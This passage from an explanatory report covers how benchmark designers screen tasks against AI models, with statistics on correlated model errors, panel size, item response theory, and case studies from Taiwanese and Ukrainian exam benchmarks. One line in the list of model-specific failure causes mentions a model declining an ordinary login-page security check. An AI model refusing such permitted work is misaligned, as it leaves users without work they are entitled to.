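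If the designer removes more templates based on the new results, such as every template with two passes in the reporting set, the reporting set becomes a second screening set and its average is too low again. Removing those templates may still be sensible, but the designer then needs a third set for the published score.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, followed most of this rule when they chose benchmarks for comparing three versions of GPT. They set the procedure in advance and ran 30 questions from each of eleven candidate benchmarks ten times per model. A benchmark qualified if at least 35% of its questions had a pass rate between 10% and 90% for at least one model, and they took the best candidate in each of three categories. They excluded the screening results from the main analysis and collected 50 new answers per question from each model. However, they reused some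 screening questions, because they included all 300 prompts of one benchmark.

The number of candidates shows how heavily the tasks were filtered. In the two pools described above, 56 of 100 templates survived when half were hard, and 25 of 100 survived when only a tenth were. Both banks had low observed pass rates, but the second had a true average pass rate of 10%. The most useful record includes every candidate's number of passes and attempts, along with any retests and revisions. With those counts, readers can estimate how true pass rates varied in the pool and correct the scores.

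## How can one tell general difficulty from one model's weakness?

A model can fail a task that it knows how to do. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Taiwan, with options A to D. The instructions illustrated the answer format with 甲, a traditional Chinese character for the first item in a list. Mistral-Large-675B copied the example's style and answered with 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁, which the grading program couldn't read. The model scored 58.2%, the lowest of those tested.

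On one subject, the program had set aside 828 of the model's answers as unreadable, but 827 were real answers in the wrong alphabet. Huang and colleagues rewrote the instruction to name the letters A to D without an example. The model's score rose to 83.9%, which put it first. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost only 17 of 60,389 answers to the same faulty prompt.

If the baseline model in a two-stage screen has a fault like this, easy templates can enter the benchmark. CentaurEval (Luo et al.) calls this "model-specific leakage" and adds the cross-model test to prevent it.

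A fault has to spoil nearly every attempt at a template to have this effect. Suppose the baseline model would solve 80% of a template's instances if the grader could read its answers. Mistral-Large lost about 3 in 10 of its correct answers with the Taiwanese prompt. A loss of that size would lower the pass rate to about 55%, and the template would almost never meet the limit of 1 pass in 20 attempts. If the fault spoiled 90% of the correct answers, the pass rate would be 8% and the template would qualify about half the time. If it spoiled 98%, the template would qualify 96% of the time. The most dangerous faults are therefore those that a particular template triggers on every attempt, such as a file type that the model's tools can't open.

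### Other causes peculiar to one model

Several other problems can make a model fail a task that is easy for others:

- Refusals. A template might ask for a check of a company's login page for security holes. One model may treat this as ordinary work and another may decline it.
- Output format. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model tuned for Taiwan, put its answer in the required box on only 32% of the examination questions and scored 16.5%. A more lenient reading of the same responses gave it 47.9%.
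- Tool failures. A missing library can stop a correct program from running, which is one of the problems that researchers could repair in CentaurEval.
- Context and length limits. A folder of documents may fit into one model's working memory but not another's, or a model may run out of space before it commits to an answer.

Removing the apparent cause of a model's failures may not fix them. On questions about accounting law, Huang and colleagues doubled the length limit for a model's reasoning from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text). The model then gave readable answers to 130 questions where it previously hadn't, but no longer did so for 103 others, and its accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the responses that hit the limit went back and forth between readings of the law without settling on one, so indecision was a likelier cause of these failures than the limit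 itself.

Faults in the grader can also affect models unequally. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) first graded answers with a program that picked out the first letter it found. The program misread answers from models that wrote at length. Correcting it changed Llama 4 Maverick's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points and the average model's by 5.

### What the cross-model test catches

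If a panel model's true pass rate on a template is 50%, the chance that it stays within CentaurEval's limit of 1 pass in 10 is 0.5^10 + 10 × 0.5^10, or about 1%. The cross-model test therefore catches nearly all templates that are easy for a panel model.

It is much less reliable for templates of middling difficulty. A template that a panel model solves 30% of the time survives about 15% of the time, and one that it solves 20% of the time survives about 38% of the time. The table gives the chance that every model stays within the limit, if all of them have the same true pass rate:

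| True pass rate | 1 model | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 97% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 91% | 84% | 64% | 41% |
| 10% | 74% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 20% | 38% | 14% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A larger panel catches more leaks but also rejects more good templates, because each extra model is another chance for a lucky pass. If every model has a true pass rate of 5%, a panel of two rejects 16% of templates, a panel of five rejects 36%, and a panel of ten rejects 59%.

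(These figures assume that each model's luck is separate. Luo and colleagues' formula uses one set of 10 instances for the whole panel. If the models find the same instances easy, their passes coincide and the larger panels reject fewer templates than the table suggests.)

Relaxing the limit for a large panel reduces this problem but lets more leaks through. With five models and a limit of 2 solved instances in 10, a template that every model solves 5% of the time survives 94% of the time. But a leaked template, where one model solves 30% of the instances and the other four solve almost none, survives 38% of the time instead of about 15%. Using more instances works better, though doubling them to 20 per model takes twice as many attempts. With a limit of 3 in 20, the good template survives 92% of the time and the leaked one 11%.

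### Rejection is not a diagnosis

Suppose the baseline model solves 0 of 20 instances and a panel model solves 2 of 10. The template fails the cross-model test, but this does not necessarily mean that the baseline model has a weakness that the other lacks.

The evidence for this is thin. With Fisher's exact test, one takes the total number of passes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them so unevenly. Here there are 2 passes among 30 attempts. If the two models were equally good, the chance that both passes would fall among the panel model's 10 attempts is

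(10 × 9) / (30 × 29) = 10.3%.

That is a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, so the result doesn't establish that the models differ. With 3 passes in 10 against 0 in 20, the p-value would be 0.03. If the baseline model had one pass in 20, the panel model would need 4 passes in 10 for a similar p-value.

The designer can still reject the template, because the rule limits pass rates regardless of their cause. But a claim that the template exposes one model's weakness needs more data. The designer could run both models on 30 fresh instances each. If the baseline model failed all of them and the other model solved five, the p-value would again be about 0.03. This comparison should exclude the original results, because the designer chose the template for its unusual results.

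### Why three models are not three independent tests

Failure by three frontier models is weaker evidence of a task's general difficulty than failure by three unrelated methods, which would be good evidence. Developers train frontier models on overlapping text and tune them in similar ways, so a weakness in one is often present in the others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It uses the published answers of 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face.

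| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and about 2 points more often on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from different companies may therefore still make many of the same mistakes.

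In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure called CAPA that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. The formula is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their results were unrelated, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 8%, for a chance agreement of 33%. If they actually agree on 60%, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.40. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

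Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, and similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

Instruction tuning may be part of the reason models share mistakes. The base versions of two similar-sized models, Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had a CAPA of 0.04, and the instruction-tuned versions had 0.17. This is a problem for the cross-model test because designers fill their panels with the most capable instruction-tuned models, which tend to share the most mistakes.

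### What a second model adds

Both of these studies are mainly about which wrong answer a model chooses. For a pass-or-fail screen, it matters more whether models fail on the same tasks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models fail at rates f₁ and f₂ and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the share of tasks on which both fail is

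f₁f₂ + ρ √(f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂)).

Consider a pool of 100 templates, of which each model on its own would fail 40. The baseline test leaves the 40 that the baseline model fails. The number that a second model also fails depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between failures | Templates left after the second model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.39 | 25 |
| 0.77 | 35 |

At a correlation of 0.77, screening with the second model removes only 5 of the 40 templates. The remaining 35 may be hard for models in general, as the designer hopes, or the two models may share a weakness that a different kind of model would lack. The pass rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

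### Effective panel size

The correlations in that example come from real tests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

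Kohli converts the correlation into an effective panel size, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. For k models with an average correlation ρ, the effective size is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For Kohli's nine models, the effective size is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so they provided about as much information as two independent models would. Adding more models with the same correlation would raise the effective size only toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

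*CentaurEval* uses three models, one as the baseline and two as the panel. Together, their effective size would be 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391), or 1.7, at Kohli's correlation and 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771), or 1.2, at the forecasting correlation. *CentaurEval* does not report the correlation for its own candidates, so the actual effective size could be outside this range.

Other work has produced similarly low figures. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.59, which made 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

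Kish's formula describes the precision of an average, so it applies only roughly to a rule that requires every model to fail. None of these studies used long agent tasks. Some correlation is also desirable in a screen, because models should fail together on tasks that are truly hard. Kohli tried to isolate the correlation due to difficulty by shuffling each model's errors among questions on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people accounted for little of the original correlation. Questions can still be hard for models for reasons that don't affect people.

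### Does a more varied panel help?

Mixing model families helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the panel's effective size from 2.18 to 1.93.

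Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in correlation between model families, but little practical benefit. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher across families. The benefit was small because, in the formula for shared failures, part of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, and a lower correlation doesn't change that part.

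Average correlations also say little about how often a whole panel fails together. Imagine two pools of 100 tasks and three models, each of which fails half of the tasks:

- In Pool 1, all three models fail 25 tasks. On each of the other 75, exactly one model fails, with 25 tasks for each model.
- In Pool 2, no task defeats all three models. Exactly two models fail each of 75 tasks, with 25 tasks for each pair, and all three solve the other 25.

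In both pools, any two models fail together on 25 tasks, the number expected if their failures were unrelated, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But a rule that keeps only the tasks every model fails would keep 25 tasks from Pool 1 and none from Pool 2.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail only about 2% of the problems. The count is small, so the true share could be from 3% to 8%, but Chen saw the same pattern on programming problems graded by running the code. Designers who want to show how much each panel model contributed should therefore publish how many templates each combination of models failed, as well as the average correlation.

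### Finding the cause

Pass rates show that models differ, but finding out why takes other data. The methods below are roughly in order of cost.

| Method | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Reading failed attempts | Saved transcripts, about five to ten per template |
| Changing the prompt or the harness | About 20 attempts under each set-up |
| Leaving one model out of the selection | Every model's results on all the candidates |
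| Comparing wrong answers | The answers themselves, with a few dozen shared mistakes |
| Item response theory | Tasks that some models pass, and either many models or many attempts by each |

### Reading failed attempts

Most of the faults in this section, such as answers in the wrong alphabet, are obvious from a few transcripts. If a fault causes half of a model's failures on a template, five randomly chosen transcripts of those failures have a 97% chance of including at least one example. If it causes a fifth of them, ten transcripts have an 89% chance.

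*ExpertCrowd-SWE* is a benchmark of changes to large software projects. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had each task's author run a frontier model on the task five times before release. If the model scored 0% on all five runs, the author had to investigate, because a broken grader would also produce that score. A senior engineer also examined the model's runs before approving a task.

Counting unreadable answers for each template and model can help a designer decide which transcripts to read first. After the trouble with the placeholder, Huang and colleagues began to treat an unusual share of unreadable answers for any subject and model as a warning about the test rather than a result about the model.

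Transcripts are less useful when the failure is in the reasoning. If a model makes a plausible mistake halfway through a long program, a reader can identify the mistake but can't tell whether other models would make it too.

### Changing the prompt or the harness

The best way to check a suspected fault is to remove it and run the model again. Huang and colleagues first converted Mistral-Large's Chinese characters to letters, which predicted a score of 83.4%. They then corrected the prompt and measured 83.9%. Because the two scores nearly match, this is strong evidence that the suspected fault caused the lost points.

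For a screened template, the designer could run 20 instances under the new prompt. If the true pass rate were still 5%, four or more passes would occur less than 2% of the time. The designer should also rerun the old prompt on the same instances, because some earlier failures will become passes by chance. In the length-limit experiment, 233 answers switched between readable and unreadable, although accuracy barely changed.

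For agents, the designer can also change the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and passes messages to and from it. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that the same model can score differently in different harnesses, which makes models hard to compare. They used one harness but gave each model the tool interface that its own provider had designed. In DeepSWE, a similar benchmark, every model gets a single command-line tool. This keeps the conditions equal, but some models may have had more practice with that tool. Provider-designed tools let each model work as it was trained to, but the tools may then cause differences in scores. If a template stays hard with both kinds of tools, the harness is unlikely to be the cause.

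### Leaving one model out

In leave-one-model-out selection, the designer repeats the screen with each model left out in turn, then scores that model on the tasks that qualify without it. If it does far better on those tasks than the models used to select them, the selection depends heavily on which models were in the screen.

A strong model should do better than a weak one on any set of tasks, so any comparison between models has to account for general ability. Huang and colleagues compared each held-out model's score on the selected questions with the average score of the models used to select them. The mid-strength held-out models scored within 3 percentage points of that average, and the two strongest scored above it, as expected from their scores on the whole pool.

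In a two-stage screen, the panel models never attempt the templates that the baseline model solves, so the designer can't tell which of those would have qualified on the panel's results alone. If the baseline test rejects 60 of 100 candidates, testing two panel models on 10 instances of each rejected template would take another 1,200 attempts, or about $4,400 at the earlier price of $3.70 per attempt. Testing them on a random 20 of the 60 would cost about $1,500 and give a reasonable estimate of how many would have qualified.

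### Comparing wrong answers

When a new model fails the same question as the screening model, the designer can check whether both gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues used this measure. On four-option questions, two models that guess at random among the three wrong options agree a third of the time. If both models miss the same 30 questions, they would agree on about 10 by chance, and on 15 or more only about 4% of the time.

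High agreement on a wrong answer suggests that the models share a misconception, or that the question has a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. It is also evidence against a weakness specific to the screening model. Low agreement suggests that the models failed for different reasons. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. The share of models choosing the most common wrong answer ranged from roughly chance level to 100%, so models that all miss a question may or may not do so for the same reason.

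The method works only if one can compare the answers. Two failed programs are rarely identical, so a designer of coding tasks would have to compare something else, such as which hidden tests each program failed.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that separate a question's difficulty from the ability of whoever attempts it. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation uses the simplest of these, the Rasch model, to compare a model's ability θ with a question's difficulty β.

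*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a version with a second number for each question, its discrimination a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − β)).

A question's discrimination measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with a model's ability. If one model's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty and another's is one unit below, their chances of passing are 88% and 12% with a discrimination of 2. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the question separates the models poorly. A question that weak models pass more often than strong ones has a negative discrimination, which may indicate a wrong answer key.

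Neither version allows for a question that is unusually hard for one particular kind of model. Test designers call this differential item functioning: two test-takers have the same overall ability but belong to different groups, and their chances of passing a given question differ. Schools use it to find exam questions that disadvantage one group of pupils. To check a benchmark, a designer could proceed as follows:

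1. Divide the models into two groups, such as those from the baseline model's family and all others.
2. Estimate the difficulty of each task separately for each group.
3. Put the two sets of estimates on a common scale, using "anchor" tasks that behave alike in both groups.
4. Flag the tasks whose two difficulties differ by more than chance would explain.

If a task's difficulty is 1.5 for the baseline family and 0 for other models, a model with ability 0 has an 18% chance of passing it if it belongs to the baseline family and a 50% chance otherwise.

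Shifts of this size do occur. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated questions with the English originals. On average, 48% of questions in MGSM, a mathematics test, and 32% in MMLU, a knowledge test, were significantly harder or easier in translation. The average shifts were 1.1 and 1.5 units. The groups are languages rather than model families, but the calculation is the same.

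Two models can also have nearly equal total scores but succeed on different questions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, using 1,348 models and 5,761 questions. One cause they measured was a tendency to do better on questions with particular correct answers. For example, a model that favours "yes" would do well on questions where "yes" is correct.

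### Weaknesses of a single model

A two-stage screen usually includes only one or two models from each family, too few to form a group. The designer can instead add a term for a single model and task, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) does for models that rate hateful comments. In a benchmark, a large positive term would mean the task is harder for that model than its general ability predicts.

One attempt can't reveal such a term, because an unexpected failure could be bad luck. Wang and colleagues ran each model 40 times on each question partly for this reason. In a template screen, the 20 instances can serve the same purpose if the template was expected to be fairly easy for the model. If the Rasch model predicts a 30% pass rate, the probability of 20 failures in a row is 0.08%, so they are strong evidence of a special weakness. If it predicts 10%, the probability is 12%, and the failures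 are weak evidence. The designer also has to allow for the number of comparisons, because 45 templates and three models give 135, of which about 7 would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

This method doesn't work on a benchmark that has already passed a strict screen. If every model fails a template, its estimated difficulty has no upper limit, and nothing indicates that it is harder for one model than for another. The designer has to analyse the original pool, including the templates that some models solved.

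### Separating the model from its harness

On agent tasks, a low score can come from the model or from the harness around it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into two parts and add them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_harness − β)).

Suppose the model's ability is 1, the harness contributes 0.5 and a template's difficulty is 2. The agent then has a 38% chance of passing each instance, and the template has only a 0.1% chance of qualifying, which requires at most 1 pass in 20. If only the harness changes, to a worse one that contributes −0.5, the pass rate falls to 18% and the template's chance of qualifying rises to about 10%, roughly a hundred times as high.

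Ge and colleagues fitted this to public results from four coding benchmarks. They then predicted the results of agents whose model and harness had each appeared in the data, but never together. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, the method scored 93%, compared with 85% for predictions based on each task's average pass rate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores were 92% and 84%.

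They also used the task description, project files, reference solution and tests to predict the difficulty of tasks that no agent had attempted. Accuracy was 76% to 84% for new tasks from a familiar benchmark. When the benchmark itself was new, accuracy was at most 70% on SWE-bench Pro and 74% on GSO, a set of tasks about making software faster. A designer could use such predictions to decide which templates to try first, but not to replace the screen.

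Adding the model's and harness's abilities assumes that a good harness helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with their own harnesses. The method also can't estimate the ability of a model or harness absent from the data. It has no term for one model's trouble with one task, which appears only as a gap between the predicted and actual pass rates. If the predicted pass rate is 38% and the baseline model fails all 20 instances, the designer should read those transcripts first.

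## Do tasks screened against some models stay hard for others?

Tasks that the screening models fail usually stay hard for other models of about the same strength, but often not for stronger ones. They can also be unfairly hard for the screening models. Three experiments have measured this by filtering test questions with some models and scoring other models on the questions that remained.

### Language tests filtered in 2021

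Phang and colleagues used 18 language models and four existing datasets to study whether filtering a test against one model makes it harder for every model or mainly for that one. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

They filtered with AFLite, which uses simple classifiers to find and delete predictable questions. In their version, the classifiers learned only from training questions and then removed easy questions from the separate set used for scoring. They ran the filter with each of the 18 models in turn and scored all 18 on each filtered set.

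Filtering made the tests harder for nearly all the models, and filtering with a stronger model generally had more effect. The models scored between 60% and 91% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Random guessing would score about 33%.

However, the model rankings on the filtered sets were unreliable. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters left scores between about 35% and 45%. With 18 models in that 10-point range, adjacent scores are only 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 questions remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so much of the order would be random. On the two common-sense tests, scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order depended on the filter.

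Phang and colleagues also checked whether a model suffers more when the filter comes from the same pretrained model, the general-purpose starting point that researchers fine-tune for a task. They fine-tuned the filter and the scored model separately, so the two had only that starting point in common. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking of 18, and none rose. (The weakest models had little or no room to fall.)

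Adversarial NLI, whose questions people wrote to fool particular models, had a similar effect. In its second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, but the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had to fool, scored markedly below chance.

The models in this study were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them for each task. The effect sizes are therefore weak evidence about today's agents. But the study shows that a filter can make questions harder for models in general while putting one model at a particular disadvantage.

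### A Ukrainian law exam with the questions hidden

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) filtered out a shortcut rather than easy questions. It used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. The state commission in charge of the exam published the questions and answers in July 2024.

One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the civil code, so someone who knows the code could prefer it without reading the question.

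To measure this, Ovcharov used an options-only condition, in which a model sees the four options but not the question and picks the most likely answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this eight times per question, with the options shuffled each time. Ovcharov rejected a question if Haiku picked the right option at least five times. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold on 2.7% of questions.

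Haiku was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It picked the right option all eight times on 1,419 questions, while random guessing would be expected to do so on 0.2 questions. The filter kept 8,128 questions, or 68% of the exam.

Haiku scored 20.4% on the kept questions with the question text still hidden. This is below chance because the filter tends to keep questions on which Haiku is biased toward a wrong option. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions.

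### Correcting for position habits

A model shown only the options can score above 25% even if it ignores what they say. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the kept questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of those questions.

Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its position habit alone. For each of the four positions, the calculation multiplies the share of the model's answers in that position by the share of right answers there, then adds the results. Llama would score 28.7% this way, so reading the options raised its score by at most half a percentage point.

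Twelve held-out models attempted the kept questions in August 2026, and five more did in November. The table gives a selection, with Haiku for comparison. (The last column comes from unrounded figures.)

| Model | Options-only score | Habit alone | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (November) | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (November) | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
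| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (November) | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (November) | 26.7% | 25.1% | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 (November) | 25.3% | 23.7% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Four of the 17 held-out models gained a lot from the options, and the other 13 gained at most 3.1 points. The four come from three companies, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's models.

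Another check needs no estimate of the habit. On 400 kept questions, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its score for each position is how often it picks that position, so the four scores must add up to 100%. They added up to 201% for GPT-5.6 and 143% for Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet also has a strong habit, scoring 12% with the answer at A and 65% with the answer at D.

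The filter kept many questions that GPT-5.6 could answer. If GPT-5.6 either recognises the right option or guesses at random, its score of 51.5% means that it recognises the right option in about 35% of the kept questions, or 2,900. Screening with GPT-5.6 as well might leave about 5,300 of the original 11,990 questions.

### What the filter did achieve

The questions that Haiku could answer from the options alone were easy for other models too. On a sample of 200 rejected questions, 11 of the first 12 held-out models scored between 52% and 79% without seeing the question. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which mostly answered A. The filter also worked for most of these models, which could infer almost nothing about the answer from the options it kept.

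The screening also made the exam harder when models could see the question. Of the 12 models, 11 scored 10 to 28 points lower on a sample of the kept questions than on the rejected ones. Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 74% on the kept questions and 91% on the rejected ones. The exception was GPT-5.6, which scored 96% on both.

### Could the strong models have memorised the exam?

The exam had been public for two years, so the strong models might have memorized its answers. Ovcharov looked for signs of this in two ways.

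GPT-4o's training data reportedly ends in October 2023, before the exam was published, and it gained only 1.2 points from the options. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is also less capable and might have gained little anyway.

The more direct test was to hide one wrong option and ask the model to reproduce it. An examiner invents the wrong options, so nobody could work out their exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of them almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, so these models may have seen some of the exam. But when given only the options, they did no better on the questions whose wrong options they could reproduce.

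The test doesn't rule out a moderate effect for Gemini, because the difference in its scores was −3 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +14. The three models tested also didn't include GPT-5.6, which gained the most from the options. Still, memorising so few questions could hardly explain an excess of 24 points.

### Does resembling the screening model make things worse?

Haiku's filter keeps questions on which Haiku tends to pick a wrong option, so it should lower scores most for models that pick the same options as Haiku. Ovcharov measured how often each of the 12 models picked the same option as Haiku, and how much lower that model's options-only score was on kept questions than on rejected ones. The two measures had a correlation of 0.89.

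Most of that strength comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which had low agreement with Haiku and almost the same score on both sets, because its answers didn't depend on the options. Without Llama, the correlation falls to 0.58, which has a p-value of about 0.06 with 11 models, so the evidence is only suggestive. The result does fit the larger drop in rank that Phang and colleagues found for models that shared the filter's starting point.

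### Fixing the format instead

Replacing the wrong options didn't solve the problem either. Ovcharov used right answers to other questions as the new wrong options, so that every option was real law. Sonnet 4.6's options-only score on a sample of 197 questions fell from 39% to 17%. Because 17% is below chance, the options still give away information, and someone could exploit the test by avoiding the ones Sonnet picks.

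A set of 1,655 questions from Swiss university law exams didn't have this problem, because its options were all references to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", which mean nothing by themselves. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% with the question hidden. A designer who can use this format doesn't need to filter out questions that models can answer from the options alone.

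Ovcharov's study covers one exam and one screening model, so it doesn't prove that every such filter fails. Ovcharov recommends screening with several models from different developers and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

### Everyday knowledge of Taiwan

Huang and colleagues tested a difficulty filter on a benchmark about everyday life in Taiwan, which they built in addition to their exam questions. Questions included who designed a well-known arts centre and whether passengers may drink water on the metro. They had seven open-weight models answer 2,665 questions and dropped the 969 that all seven answered correctly. The models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the remaining 1,696 questions, and this range became the benchmark's target band.

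They then ran their leave-one-model-out test, scoring each model on the questions that the other six selected, and published the results for six of the seven:

| Held-out model | Score on all 2,665 questions | Score on the selected questions | Average of the other six | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% | +20.7 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% | +5.1 |
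| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 57.2% | −1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% | −1.8 |

When held out, each of the four mid-ranked models scored within 3 points of the average of the others. If the selected questions had been hard only for the models used to select them, every held-out model would have scored well above that average. Mistral-Large scored far above it, but it had also been about 12 points above the others on the full set, and removing nearly a thousand easy questions widens such gaps.

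Figures calculated from the table also show that each held-out model correctly answered between 83% and 98% of the discarded questions, which the other six models had all answered correctly. Questions that are easy for six models are therefore usually easy for a seventh.

The ranking also stayed the same, except that Nemotron and Gemma-3, which were 0.2 points apart on slightly different sets of questions, changed places. Filtering can't reorder the models inside the pool, because dropping a question that every model answers correctly takes one right answer from each. It could have changed where a held-out model ranked, so the held-out results are evidence that the ranking is stable under a gentle filter.

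Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the selection, scored 59.0% on the finished benchmark, 1 point above the pool's average.

### How long does the difficulty last?

Huang and colleagues fixed their pool on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, the public leaderboard had scores for 108 models, 22 of them above the target band. Eight models scored over 85%, and the best scored 91.6%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark of this kind has two lifetimes. Its calibration lifetime, how long a stated range of scores stays true, was six or seven weeks here. Its discriminative lifetime, how long it can still separate models, is much longer, because leaderboard scores still ranged from 0% to 91.6%. Even models that wrote their answers in the required format differed by as much as 66 points.

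Six weeks may be a misleading measure of how fast AI progresses, because the pool contained only open-weight models, while Google's Gemini models hold the top three places on the leaderboard. Some models above the band may already have been stronger than the pool when the designers fixed it, in which case the stated range was wrong for the strongest models from the start.

### Why the results differ

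A stronger model's success is a problem in the Ukrainian experiment but not in the Taiwanese one. Mistral-Large scores 75% on questions about Taiwan, presumably because it knows more about Taiwan. That benchmark is working as intended, and a knowledge test can still be good after it becomes easier. GPT-5.6 scores 51.5% on the Ukrainian exam without seeing the questions, so it is passing without the ability the exam is supposed to test. Filtering out questions with known shortcuts doesn't help when a stronger model finds shortcuts that the filter missed.

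Otherwise the two experiments agree. Haiku's filter worked against most models of roughly its own strength but failed against several stronger ones. The Taiwanese selection was equally hard for mid-ranked models but easier for Mistral-Large. Ovcharov suggests that filters built with today's models will fail against later ones in the same way. Across 11 of the held-out models, the correlation between ability and options-only score was 0.81, but two models account for most of it, so the prediction is still a conjecture.

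How much a filter changes the ranking of models seems to depend on how strict it is. The Taiwanese filter removed 36% of the questions and left the scores of the models in the pool spread over 28 points, so their order hardly changed. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters in 2021 left every model close to chance, so small differences changed the ranking. CentaurEval's screen is also strict, so its tasks can rank only models that solve at least some of them.

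### Is screening useful curation?

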